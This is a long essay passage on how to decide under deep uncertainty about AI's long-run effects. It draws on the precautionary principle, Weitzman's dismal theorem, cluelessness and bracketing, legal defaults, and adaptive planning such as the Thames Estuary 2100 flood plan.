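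The principle suits an agnostic in one respect, because Taleb and colleagues ask whether harm could spread everywhere before they ask how likely it is. They think engineers and scientists can often tell whether harm could spread this way from how a system is connected. So they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread through nature, but not nuclear power, whose accidents do more limited damage. AI systems can copy themselves across a global network, and Cowen doesn't rule out extinction, so he would have trouble showing that AI is exempt from the principle.

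He could still object to the standard of proof. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that the genetically engineered crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues hold that evidence of this kind can't rule out ruin, because a system may look safe until it fails. That is true, but hardly any new technology could meet such a standard, and some that fail it would protect people from other disasters.

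### How an unknown spread fattens the tails

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a more mathematical reason for caution, which he called the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He intended the reasoning to apply to other catastrophes as well. It starts from the fact that people who don't know how widely outcomes vary should consider extreme outcomes more likely than people who do.

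Suppose two towns are planning flood walls, and flood heights in both follow a bell curve. Engineers in the first town know that the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2 metres. The second town has only a short flood record, and its engineers think the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 metre or 3 metres.

| Chance that a flood exceeds the average by more than | Spread known to be 2 m | Spread equally likely to be 1 m or 3 m |
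|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 in 740 | 1 in 88 |
| 12 m | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 63,000 |

Both towns have the same average guess about the spread, but the second should consider a 12-metre excess about 16,000 times more likely than the first should. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the spread is 3 metres.

Suppose the engineers can't put any upper limit on the spread. When they average over all the possibilities, the chance of an extreme flood shrinks with height much more slowly than under a bell curve. Each doubling of the height might divide the chance by only 16. Statisticians call this a fat tail. A longer record makes the tail thinner, but Weitzman stresses that a limited record can't get rid of it.

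The second part of the argument concerns how bad the losses are. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In one standard formula, welfare is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption. Each halving of consumption then lowers welfare by twice as much as the previous halving, and the total loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

If the chance that consumption halves *k* times is proportional to 1/*k*⁴ and the loss grows as 2ᵏ, each case contributes to the expected loss in proportion to 2ᵏ/*k*⁴. This ratio is about 0.1 when *k* is 10, 6.6 when it is 20 and 1,300 when it is 30. Among severe disasters, the worse ones add more, so the expected loss has no limit. If the chances followed a bell curve, they would eventually fall faster than the losses grow, and the total would be finite.

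Weitzman put a cap on the possible loss from climate change, rather than concluding that people should spend everything they have on preventing it. He showed that the result could then depend heavily on where the cap was. A standard cost-benefit analysis might look precise while depending mostly on someone's guess about how bad the end of civilisation would be.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics but thought the theorem held only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk (Nordhaus, 2010). The condition that losses have no limit is the harder one to accept. It implies that people would give up almost everything to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it all, which people don't do.

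Writing about the theorem in 2011, the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that once we put a limit on the loss, a fat tail doesn't always justify spending more than a thin one. A thin-tailed forecast with a high chance of serious damage can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one with a tiny chance of total disaster. So it matters how likely moderately bad outcomes are, and we can't learn that from the shape of the tail. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular mathematical form.

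Cowen treats ignorance as a reason not to be impressed by extreme dangers, but Weitzman's simple idea reverses this reasoning, because ignorance can make those dangers more likely. However, not knowing the spread also makes extremely good outcomes more likely. Weitzman's conclusion is dismal because, in formulas like −1/*C*, the gains from growing richer have a limit and the losses from growing poorer don't. Someone who thought that advanced AI could make life better without limit might get an infinite expected gain as well, and then the calculation would give no answer. Weitzman's conclusion therefore also depends on a premise about how much worse a loss is than a missed gain.

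### A rule that forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who demands years of extra trials before approving a drug protects some patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. If she must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, she can neither approve the drug nor delay it. A government that applied the principle to AI would have the same problem, because releasing AI might lead to catastrophe, while holding it back might leave people without a defence against an engineered plague.

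The usual answer is to restrict the principle. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, adopts the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for when maximin makes sense. People must have little reliable information about the probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner adds that they should consider only realistic threats. Otherwise, anyone could defeat a precaution by inventing a story in which it destroys the world.

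This version escapes Sunstein's objection when only one option has a realistic chance of ending in disaster. Suppose a factory can use either of two equally good dyes, but one might poison the city's water. The factory should use the other, even if nobody can estimate the chance of poisoning. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about environmental cases, and favours a set of practices from navigation that can't be ranked from weak to strong. That may show that precaution involves more than Gardiner's principle, but the advice about the dyes still holds.

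AI is very different from the dyes. Cowen meets Gardiner's first condition, since he thinks nobody knows the probabilities. But he cares a great deal about the gains and thinks holding back could also end badly, so the principle doesn't apply for him. A pessimist who considers the gains unimportant next to survival, and thinks a slower pace is fairly safe, would have to hold back under the principle. The two could be equally ignorant about AI's long-run results and still disagree about whether the principle applies. Each also needs a view about which threats are realistic, and a complete agnostic has no such view.

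The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a replacement that accounts for the drawbacks of precautions. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that reasonable people can give extra weight to worse results even when they know the odds. In one version of her rule, you start with an option's worst result and add the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability.

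Suppose going ahead with a technology has a 90% chance of scoring 100 and a 10% chance of scoring −100, while holding back scores 70 for certain. The expected value of going ahead is 80, but under Buchak's rule it scores only

−100 + 0.9² × 200 = 62,

so a cautious person should hold back. If success were worth 120 instead of 100, going ahead would score about 78, and she should go ahead. Under maximin, by contrast, a larger gain would make no difference.

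Buchak also explains why a government might have to be more cautious than its citizens are for themselves. If you don't know how someone feels about risk, she argues, you shouldn't take a risk for them unless every reasonable person would take it. Future generations can't be asked, so governments should give a lot of weight to the worst results when choosing policies that could harm them. This principle is attractive, and it would justify a cautious government. But the patient waiting for a cure is also reasonable, and she may prefer the gamble. The government can't respect both her attitude and the most cautious one, and if it chooses the cautious one, it takes a risk with her life.

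Buchak's rule requires probabilities, so it can't help someone who has none. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that this kind of caution is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown odds. If she is right, people can have good reason to hold back even when they know the odds, and learning more about the technology wouldn't necessarily make them bolder.

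### What waiting could teach

Another argument for holding back doesn't depend on disliking risk. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a natural area. People who preserve a valley this year can still build on it next year, but they can't get the valley back once they've built on it. So if they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an additional benefit, which economists call option value.

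Suppose an irreversible step will turn out to be worth either +100 or −100, with equal chances. Taking it now has an expected value of 0. Waiting costs 10, and there is a probability *q* that it reveals which result the step would have. If waiting reveals the answer, you take the step when the news is good and gain 100, and otherwise you don't take it and gain nothing, which averages 50. If you learn nothing, you are back where you started, with an expected value of 0. Waiting is therefore worth

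50*q* − 10,

which is more than 0 only if *q* is above 0.2.

| Chance that waiting reveals the answer | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | −10 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 100% | 40 |

An optimist needs to expect more from waiting to justify it. If she thinks the step has a 70% chance of turning out well, taking it now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 30 + 30*q*, so waiting is better only if *q* is above a third. If she puts the chance at 90%, waiting is only as good as taking the step now, even if it is certain to give her an answer.

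This is a better argument for caution than fear of the unknown because it explains what people would gain by holding back. It also makes clear what a supporter of delay has to show. Aschenbrenner, in effect, thought *q* was low in 2023 but might rise. He opposed a six-month pause that year because he thought too little useful research was under way for the extra time to help much, and that companies would use it to prepare for larger training runs. But he thought a pause might be worthwhile later, when there was more good alignment research and more capable models could help with it.

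People may also have to go ahead to learn. Researchers can't observe how a powerful system behaves until somebody has built it, just as nobody could have learned much about aeroplane safety by studying balloons. If people learn more from small, reversible steps than from waiting, option value favours taking those steps. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, since a country might never recover a lost lead and patients might die during the delay. Anyone who argues from option value therefore has to compare which options each course would close off.

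Someone who is wholly agnostic about whether people would learn anything by waiting can't use the argument, because if *q* could be anywhere from 0 to 1, waiting could be worth anything from −10 to 40. To narrow that range, she needs a view about how much people are likely to learn from research, perhaps based on how far the past year's experiments changed the minds of those who understood them. Cowen accepts that people can predict the short term, so he could have such a view.

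## When does agnosticism leave one unable to act?

Ancient critics of scepticism argued that a person with no views couldn't do anything. Greek and Roman sceptics claimed to suspend judgment about everything, and the rival Stoics replied that nobody can even eat lunch without accepting that what is on the plate is food. Plutarch records the taunt that somebody who suspends judgment has no reason to leave a room by the door instead of walking into the wall. According to one story, friends had to follow Pyrrho, whom later sceptics treated as their founder, to keep him away from carts, cliffs and dogs. But his ancient biographer also says he lived to nearly ninety, so the story may be false.

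Sextus Empiricus, a physician who probably wrote around 200 AD, gave the fullest surviving answer in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. He thought a sceptic could follow how things appear without any belief about how they really are. A sceptic who finds honey sweet can eat it without deciding whether it is sweet by nature. Sextus listed four guides for everyday life: what people naturally perceive and think, feelings such as hunger, the laws and customs of their country, and the skills they have learned. Critics asked what a sceptic would do if a tyrant ordered him to commit a terrible act, since he would have to obey or refuse. Sextus replied that the sceptic would perhaps choose by the laws and customs he grew up with.

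Custom is a weaker guide to a technology without precedent, because people have to decide which custom applies. Suppose a hospital is considering software that diagnoses patients. It would buy the software as it buys a scanner but rely on it as it relies on a doctor. Hospitals test a new scanner once and then use it for years, but they supervise a newly qualified doctor for a long time. To choose between these customs, somebody has to judge which likeness matters more. Sextus's other guides help only a little. An engineer's skills still apply to many of the software's parts, but some people feel mostly excitement about AI and others mostly fear. And if Cowen is right that people who have known only technological calm are poor judges of radical change, their customs may be poor guides to it too.

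### Two beaches and a dog

In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that people know almost nothing about the consequences of what they do. He used this to argue against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. A driver who stops at a traffic light delays the cars behind her. The delay slightly changes when some of those drivers conceive children, and therefore which children they have, and those children go on to change other lives. In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2019), Mogensen repeats a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who said he had rescued Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

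In Lenman's best-known example, a D-Day commander has to choose between two French beaches for the invasion. One will probably turn out much better than the other, with enormous consequences for the war and for civilisation, but he has no military reason to prefer either. The only difference he knows of is that a dog will break its leg if the troops land on one of them. Lenman thinks the dog gives him at best an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach. If we judge acts by all their results, ordinary decisions are much like this one, since the results we can foresee are tiny compared with those we can't.

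Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the distant effects of an act cannot be assumed to fade away or cancel out. If a small act changes who is born, its effects grow with each generation. To see why they don't cancel, suppose each effect makes the world one unit better or worse, with equal chances and independently of the rest. The total will on average be about 8 units from zero after 100 effects, and about 80 units from zero after 10,000. Good and bad effects largely offset each other, but what remains keeps growing and will usually outweigh the small benefit someone had in mind.

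Lenman prefers moral theories that judge people by their character and intentions. An agnostic could adopt one and conclude that she shouldn't lie about a new technology or break her promises to those who paid for it. She couldn't always use the theory to decide whether to release the technology. Recklessness is a fault of character, for example, but to know whether a release would be reckless, she has to judge how dangerous the technology is.

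In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) replies to Lenman that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, and that we have good reason to follow the better ones. People who rescue drowning children will do much more good than harm overall, even if one of the children was Hitler. This answer is convincing for acts that people have repeated many times. But to apply it to a radically new technology, we would first have to know which pattern the technology belonged to, and the same difficulty arose with custom.

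### Cowen's reply

Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), grants that nobody can foresee the long run but argues that we can still judge acts by their results. He imagines a suicide bomber about to detonate a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping him would save millions of people, but it would also change who is born later, and one of those people might be another Hitler. Cowen thinks we should obviously stop him anyway. He adds that there is some chance the future will be short, perhaps because an asteroid will hit the Earth. If we know which act is best in that case and know nothing about the other cases, we should choose that act.

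Cowen explains the dog example with what he calls the Principle of Roughness. Someone who thinks Beethoven and Mozart are roughly equal doesn't have to declare Beethoven the better composer when a scholar finds another of his two-minute piano pieces, but fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth would justify doing so. Similarly, a dog's broken leg may be too small to settle the choice of beach, but Cowen thinks a hundred civilian deaths would settle it. In his view, the long-run effects of everything we do are uncertain, and only large benefits stand out against that uncertainty.

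This is persuasive about the civilians, but the reason can't only be that a hundred lives is a lot, because the better beach might save a hundred thousand. If the unknown effects of the two landings are equal in expectation, even the benefit to the dog should settle the choice. If they aren't equal, a hundred lives may be too few to settle it. So Cowen needs some idea of how large the uncertainty is before he can say which benefits exceed it.

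Cowen also argues that a slight clue about the main stakes can be enough to act on. Suppose the commander knows that one beach would be better in a windstorm, which is rare at that time of year, but has no idea which is better in calm weather. Cowen says the commander should choose that beach. If the chance of a storm is 1% and the right beach would then save 100,000 lives, the clue is worth 1,000 lives on average. Again, this argument works if the two beaches are exactly balanced in calm weather. If the commander can't compare them at all, 1,000 lives might not be enough to settle the choice.

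Cowen answers that total ignorance is rare. Even when nobody can give probabilities, he says, some things are more uncertain than others, and we usually know at least a little about the major consequences. In another of his examples, terrorists have infected a million children with smallpox, and doctors have two untested remedies. Either might cure anywhere from none of the children to all of them, but one seems slightly more likely to cure more. Nobody would give up on curing the children just because the range is so wide, and the doctors should use the remedy that looks slightly better.

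He draws a lesson for politics. Suppose your view about policy has a 2% chance of being right and each of about 65 rival views has a 1.5% chance. Yours is the best view available, so you should act on it, much as a gambler should bet on the number that a crooked roulette wheel slightly favours. But your view is probably wrong, so you should hold it modestly and tolerate people who disagree.

The advice needs a qualification, because Cowen imagines that acting on a mistaken view could end civilisation. In that case, following the 2% view carries a 98% chance of disaster. A compromise that nobody thinks is ideal would be better if it seldom led to disaster.

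### Is extinction one of Cowen's big events?

Cowen calls his position "big event consequentialism". He argues that uncertainty should make us care less about small benefits and relatively more about very good and very bad events, such as ending poverty or preventing the use of nuclear weapons. He describes these events as important in practice, raising obvious moral issues and having a value that no benevolent observer would dispute. Human extinction clearly fits that description. Cowen says that if a disaster destroyed 99.9999% of the intelligent life in the universe, it would be fatuous to suggest that something better might come of it. Yet in his 2023 post he mentions extinction mainly to explain why the possibility should not impress us very much.

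In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen's main goal was to maximise sustainable economic growth while respecting human rights almost absolutely. Because growth compounds, its benefits become large enough to stand out despite our uncertainty about the long run. After a century, an economy that grows by 1% a year is 2.7 times as large, and one that grows by 2% is 7.2 times as large. Someone with this goal has a strong reason to want AI. But Cowen also counted the stability of civilisation among the questions that matter most, since growth can't benefit anyone if everybody dies.

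He can partly reconcile these positions. In the 2006 paper he says we should be firm about important goals but tentative about how to reach them. We know that stopping the bomber prevents an explosion, but nobody knows as clearly that slowing AI down would prevent extinction. So he could consistently treat preventing extinction as a great goal, support alignment research, and oppose a pause.

His advice to decline the argument is hard to reconcile with the paper. If a slight clue is enough to decide between two policies, people have to look for clues, and they can do so only by discussing how likely each policy is to end in disaster. His view that we should take the plunge is also a view about means, so by the standard he set in 2006, he should hold it tentatively.

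### When unknown effects don't cancel

Lenman's problem looks less serious if we distinguish an act's actual results from its expected results. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. This might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the kerb. Greaves points out that for every way helping could cause harm, there is an equally plausible way that not helping could cause the same harm. The unforeseen effects will almost certainly matter more than the old lady's convenience, but they add nothing to the expected difference between the two acts, so you can ignore them and help her.

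Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Her solution relies on some form of the principle of indifference, and she admits that nobody has stated a version that gives the right answer in every case. But she argues that we can't reject all such reasoning, because doctors rely on it when they interpret medical trials. Such reasoning seems right in the old lady's case, where the stories match so closely.

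Complex cluelessness arises when we have particular reasons to expect lasting good from each option and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children could make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might exhaust resources, but it might produce more inventions. Some critics worry that foreign charity makes voters less likely to demand health care from their own governments. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we have no reason to think they cancel out. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires us to be 50% confident of something merely because the arguments for and against it are inconclusive.

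Decisions about AI are mostly of this kind. Building it faster could bring cures sooner but leave less time to learn how to control it. It might also help democracies defend themselves, or help a small group seize power in one. We can't match each of these stories with one in which building AI more slowly has exactly the same effect. An agnostic therefore can't say that the unknown effects of going faster and going slower cancel out, as they do for the old lady.

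People often find such choices uncomfortable, and Greaves thinks this needs explaining. The donkey in the story of Buridan's ass starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay, but a sensible person would pick one and feel no unease. Greaves considers whether hard choices cause unease because every option is permissible, every option is wrong, or there is no fact about which options are permissible. She tentatively prefers the last explanation, which accounts for the discomfort but doesn't help anyone choose.

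Greaves also observes that everyday decisions, such as whether to have children, take a job or give up caffeine, have the same structure. Most people manage to make them, and she thinks someone regularly paralysed by them would be close to mentally ill. So complex cluelessness doesn't make action impossible. But people who choose a career usually learn from friends, from their first few months and from their own changing tastes, and they can often leave. People deciding about an entirely new technology have much less of that help.

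### Why small improvements don't help

Mogensen develops the problem by comparing bed nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while bed nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. Bed nets seem the easy choice if we ignore effects on human extinction. But Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies at least ten quadrillion future lives. So if a donation saves one child but raises the risk of extinction by more than one in ten quadrillion, it does more harm than good. Nobody can measure such a small effect or even tell whether the donation raises or lowers the risk.

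If the wish does more good on some of a person's probabilities and the nets do more good on others, the permissive rule of maximality lets her choose either. But she doesn't regard the two as equally good. Suppose she can say only that a donation for nets would do somewhere between 40 lives' worth less good and 60 lives' worth more good than a wish. The charity then finds a way to save five more children with the same money. The range moves to between 35 worse and 65 better, and she still has no reason to prefer the nets. If she had thought the options exactly equal, the five extra lives would have made her prefer the nets.

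This is the mark of incomparability, and Cowen makes the same point when he says that one more piano piece doesn't make Beethoven better than Mozart. The example also shows how large a benefit has to be to outweigh the uncertainty. The charity would have to save more than 40 extra children. If the range runs to trillions of lives because of tiny effects on the risk of extinction, hardly any benefit we can see will be large enough.

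Mogensen acknowledges that he can't prove a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and he relies on a strong intuition that they should be. He claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is correct. He says he is inclined to think the bed nets are the better choice, but doesn't know how to defend that without understating our uncertainty. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that he himself understates our uncertainty by leaving out matters about which people should be especially clueless.

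His argument also applies to attempts to prevent extinction. Even if extinction would be the worst possible outcome, he says, we have no good evidence that particular projects reduce the risk. Cowen could use this against people who want to slow AI down, but he would have to accept that it applies equally to speeding AI up.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The examples so far involve effects that people can name, such as population growth. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks that effects nobody has thought of make the problem worse. *The Train to Arbitraryland* quotes a premise of his argument, that our unawareness of such effects makes our understanding of any two actions' consequences too coarse for us to compare their expected values.

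A small amount of unawareness can have this effect. Suppose the results we have thought of favour one policy by 10 points. We set aside a 5% probability for everything we haven't thought of, and in those cases the policy could be anywhere from 1,000 points better to 1,000 points worse. Its overall advantage is then somewhere between

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5

and

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5,

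so we can't say whether it is better or worse. Nor is there a principled way to choose the 5%, since nobody can estimate how much they have overlooked by examining what they have noticed.

For small choices like helping the old lady, one can reasonably reply that the things nobody has thought of cancel out, because they are as likely to favour one option as the other. This reply is less convincing when two policies would lead to very different worlds, because the surprises in a world full of powerful AI needn't be of the same kind or size as those in a world without it.

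*The Train to Arbitraryland* uses simplified choices that nobody faces to argue that the most radical versions of DiGiovanni's thesis are implausible. If we can compare two options in even one such case, unawareness doesn't always prevent comparison. But DiGiovanni's premise concerns the actions that people can take, so his critics also need a realistic case. Cowen's bomber is a good candidate. We haven't thought of everything that might follow from the destruction of Manhattan, but hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to be neutral about it.

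### Setting aside what is unclear

If the unclear effects make every choice incomparable, we could try leaving those effects out. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into an exact rule called bracketing. In their example, which uses Mogensen's charities and invented numbers, future generations lose 100 points if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if you pay for a wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if you pay for bed nets.

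| Expected value for | Bed nets | Wish |
|---|---|---|
| The child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| The child who makes a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to 5 | 5 |
| Everyone | −60 to 15 | 6 |

It is unclear which donation is better for everyone together, but only because of future generations. If you set them aside, bed nets are better by 10 to 1.

Cowen did something similar when deciding what to do about the bomber. He couldn't judge the long futures, so he based his decision on the possibility of a short one, which he could judge.

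The simplest form of bracketing sets aside each person for whom the better option is unclear, which can lead us to choose a policy that is certain to do less good. Suppose one policy gives Ann 1 point and gives 10 points to either Bill or Carol, depending on something nobody can predict. A second policy gives Ann nothing and gives 20 points to whichever of Bill and Carol the first policy would have left out. The second policy produces 20 points in total instead of 11, whatever happens. But it is unclear which policy is better for Bill, and likewise for Carol. If we set both of them aside, only Ann is left, and we choose the first policy.

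Kollin and colleagues therefore favour a version based on the largest groups of people for whom the answer is clear. Here the answer is clear for all three people together, so nobody is set aside and the rival policy wins. In the charity example, the largest such group is the two children, so the bed nets still win.

This version can still rank options in a circle. Suppose these are the results of three policies, and nobody has any idea which of the two cases will arise:

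| | Ann, in either case | Bill, in case 1 | Bill, in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Policy C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Bill, so the ranking depends on Ann, and A is better for her. It is also unclear whether B or C is better for Bill, and B is better for Ann. But C is better for Bill than A in both cases, by more than Ann loses, so C ranks above A. Someone who followed this ranking one step at a time could agree to a series of exchanges that left her worse off than when she began. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her consider whole plans in advance and rule out any that she would later have a clear reason to abandon. They aren't confident that this is the best solution, and they suspect that it sometimes fails to recommend gathering useful information. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a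 forum post that explains the theory to a wider audience, likewise objects that the theory can set aside the value of information along with everything else. That would be a serious fault for an agnostic, who has more reason than most people to want to learn.

The result also depends on how we divide up the people affected. If we count the child at risk of malaria and future generations as one group, it is unclear which donation is better for that group. The only clear effect left is on the child who makes a wish, so we should pay for the wish. Kollin and colleagues ask for a fine division, perhaps into short episodes of people's lives or small regions of space and time, which rules out this grouping. They still need to justify a fine division, just as people who count scenarios need to justify splitting them one way instead of another.

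Bracketing can also extend to moral theories. Someone may be unsure whether only results matter or whether promises matter as well. If the theory about results can't compare her options, no average of the two theories can either. She could then set aside the theory about results and keep her promise.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people now over trying to improve the distant future. They accept that extinction would be bad but argue that efforts to prevent it may backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to stop pandemics could help someone make a weapon. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that reasonable probabilities don't vary that much. They think no reasonable estimate could put the benefit of work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident.

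The conclusion may matter less for AI than it seems to. Many pessimists expect a catastrophe within the lifetimes of people alive today, so setting aside the distant future doesn't remove their main concern. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. Bracketing would also set aside people alive today only if it were unclear whether a policy made them safer. Both sides would then have to argue about how well particular safety measures work, which is a narrower question than what AI will do to the world.

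### Deadlines, budgets and licences

A person who can't compare two options may still have to take one of them by a deadline. Under the US Constitution, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it to Congress. If he does neither, the bill normally becomes law, but it dies if Congress has adjourned and he can't return it. Suppose the bill requires AI companies to get a licence before they release a powerful model, and the president is so agnostic that he takes no action. Whether the companies need licences then depends on whether Congress's adjournment prevented him from returning the bill.

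Officials who grant licences are in the same position. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Companies can sell dietary supplements without approval, and the agency has to show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from the market. An official with no view about the safety of two new pills would therefore keep one off the market and leave the other on sale, only because one is legally a drug and the other a supplement. In most countries, developers need no licence to release an AI model, so an agnostic government leaves that decision to the developers. If the law required a licence, the same government would block every release by doing nothing.

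People who have no strong view often accept whatever the default is. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that 12% of Germans had agreed to donate their organs after death, compared with more than 99% of Austrians. Germans had to sign up, while Austrian law counted people as donors unless they objected. The two countries' opinions are unlikely to have differed that much.

Whoever lists the options has a similar influence over how a fixed budget is divided. Suppose a ministry has £100 million for AI and can't say whether the money would do more good in safety research or in new uses for AI. It might divide the money equally to avoid taking sides. If the list has two items, safety and new uses, each gets £50 million. If an official has listed new uses in hospitals, schools, farming and transport separately, safety is one of five items and gets £20 million. If the ministry instead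 repeats last year's budget, whoever wrote that budget decides the split.

The wording of a question can have the same effect. Suppose a panel of five votes on a company's application to release a model, with two members in favour, two against and the chair abstaining because she has no view. A motion to approve the application fails on a tie and the company has to wait, but a motion to block the release also fails, and then the company can go ahead. The chair abstains in both cases, so the person who drafted the motion has determined the outcome.

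She could toss a coin, which would at least stop the drafter from deciding. But that would give approval and refusal equal chances, and people the model might harm could reasonably ask why she chose those odds.

Following the default can be sensible when the default reflects experience, which is close to what Sextus recommended. After a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Developers can release most software without permission, partly because mistakes in ordinary programs have usually done little damage and programmers could fix them afterwards. An official who leaves that rule in place for advanced AI is relying on the AI's mistakes being equally easy to fix, even if she has never formed an opinion on whether they are.

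## How do planners act without trusting a forecast?

Engineers who build reservoirs, railways and flood walls have to commit money decades before anyone knows how much water or traffic to expect. Some of them now look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely future. They also decide in advance what would make them change the plan they choose.

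### Testing one plan in thousands of futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes at RAND set out robust decision making, the best-known version of this approach. They agree with Cowen that any small set of stories about the long-run future is bound to be wrong. They ask which actions today would be consistent with people's long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring.

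Analysts first list the actions they could take, the uncertain facts they can't control, the ways these might interact, and the measures different people would use to judge the result. A computer combines them into hundreds or millions of scenarios. The analysts then propose a plan, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it, and compare the trade-offs in each version.

Suppose a town has to decide how much generating capacity to build for data centres. In ten years they could need anything from 0 to 1,000 megawatts (MW). Each megawatt costs £1 million to build now, and each megawatt the town is short will cost £3 million in emergency power. The town first considers building 500 MW. It counts the plan as a failure if its regret, the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight, is above £300 million. The town runs simulations and finds that the plan fails if demand is below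 200 MW or above 650 MW.

So the town revises its plan to build 250 MW, spend £20 million preparing a second site, and add capacity there for £1.2 million per megawatt if demand grows. This works if demand grows gradually, but if it jumps, the builders can't add capacity fast enough.

| Demand in ten years | Regret from building 500 MW | Regret from building 250 MW and expanding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | £400m | £170m |
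| 400 MW, reached gradually | £100m | £50m |
| 800 MW, reached gradually | £600m | £130m |
| 800 MW, reached suddenly | £600m | £1,120m |

The revised plan fails only if demand jumps suddenly to more than 390 MW. The town still has to weigh that danger, but it can do so with a much less precise forecast. If it is considering two possible futures, demand of 100 MW and a sudden jump to 800 MW, the revised plan is better unless the jump is more than about 31% likely. People who can't agree on the probability of the jump may still agree that it is below 31%. Someone using minimax regret would reject the revised plan because of its worst case, however unlikely that case was.

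Lempert and his co-authors had a computer search for futures in which a strategy would fail, because people are good at spotting patterns but tend to ignore inconvenient facts. Their test case was how the world economy could keep growing through the century without ruining the environment. RAND experts stood in for people on different sides of the debate, and the team scored each future on four measures, ranging from living standards in rich countries to the welfare of the whole world, including its environment. None of the fixed strategies, from staying on course to a crash effort, was robust. The team then tried a strategy that set an environmental milestone and adjusted later policy to meet it, and searched for the future in which that strategy did worst. They then added a "safety valve", which lets governments relax the milestone if meeting it costs too much, and searched for the new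 strategy's worst cases too.

### Moving the dates on the Thames

The town's revised plan and the safety valve both depend on people changing course as they learn. Planners call a fuller version of this approach "adaptive pathways." They map several possible sequences of action, choose signposts to watch, and decide at what points they would move to the next step or switch to another sequence.

The flood plan for the Thames Estuary is a leading example of acting without trusting a forecast. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river at Woolwich, keeps storm tides out of central London. Together with long stretches of walls and embankments, it helps protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from rivers and the sea in England, published a plan to the end of the century without knowing how fast the sea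 would rise. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), its staff monitor ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that they check these every five years and review the whole plan every ten.

One trigger is how often the Barrier closes. Staff close it when a tide would otherwise overtop the walls upstream, and as the sea rises they will have to close it for ordinary high tides too. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* warns that frequent closures would leave too little time for maintenance, disrupt shipping and worsen water quality upstream. The agency therefore limits closures to an average of 50 a year. Raising the walls upstream delays reaching that limit, because the Barrier can then stay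 open for higher tides. The agency first used the average height of spring tides to predict when closures would reach the limit. A newer tool, described by Brand and Haigh, simulates many possible futures, allowing for storm surges, tidal cycles and changes in river flow.

In its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the Environment Agency fixed the height to which it would raise the walls at each stage, but not the dates. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can do the same work sooner. It also kept several options open for the Thames Barrier. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results of the first full review, which tested this approach.

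| Step | Original deadline | Deadline after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

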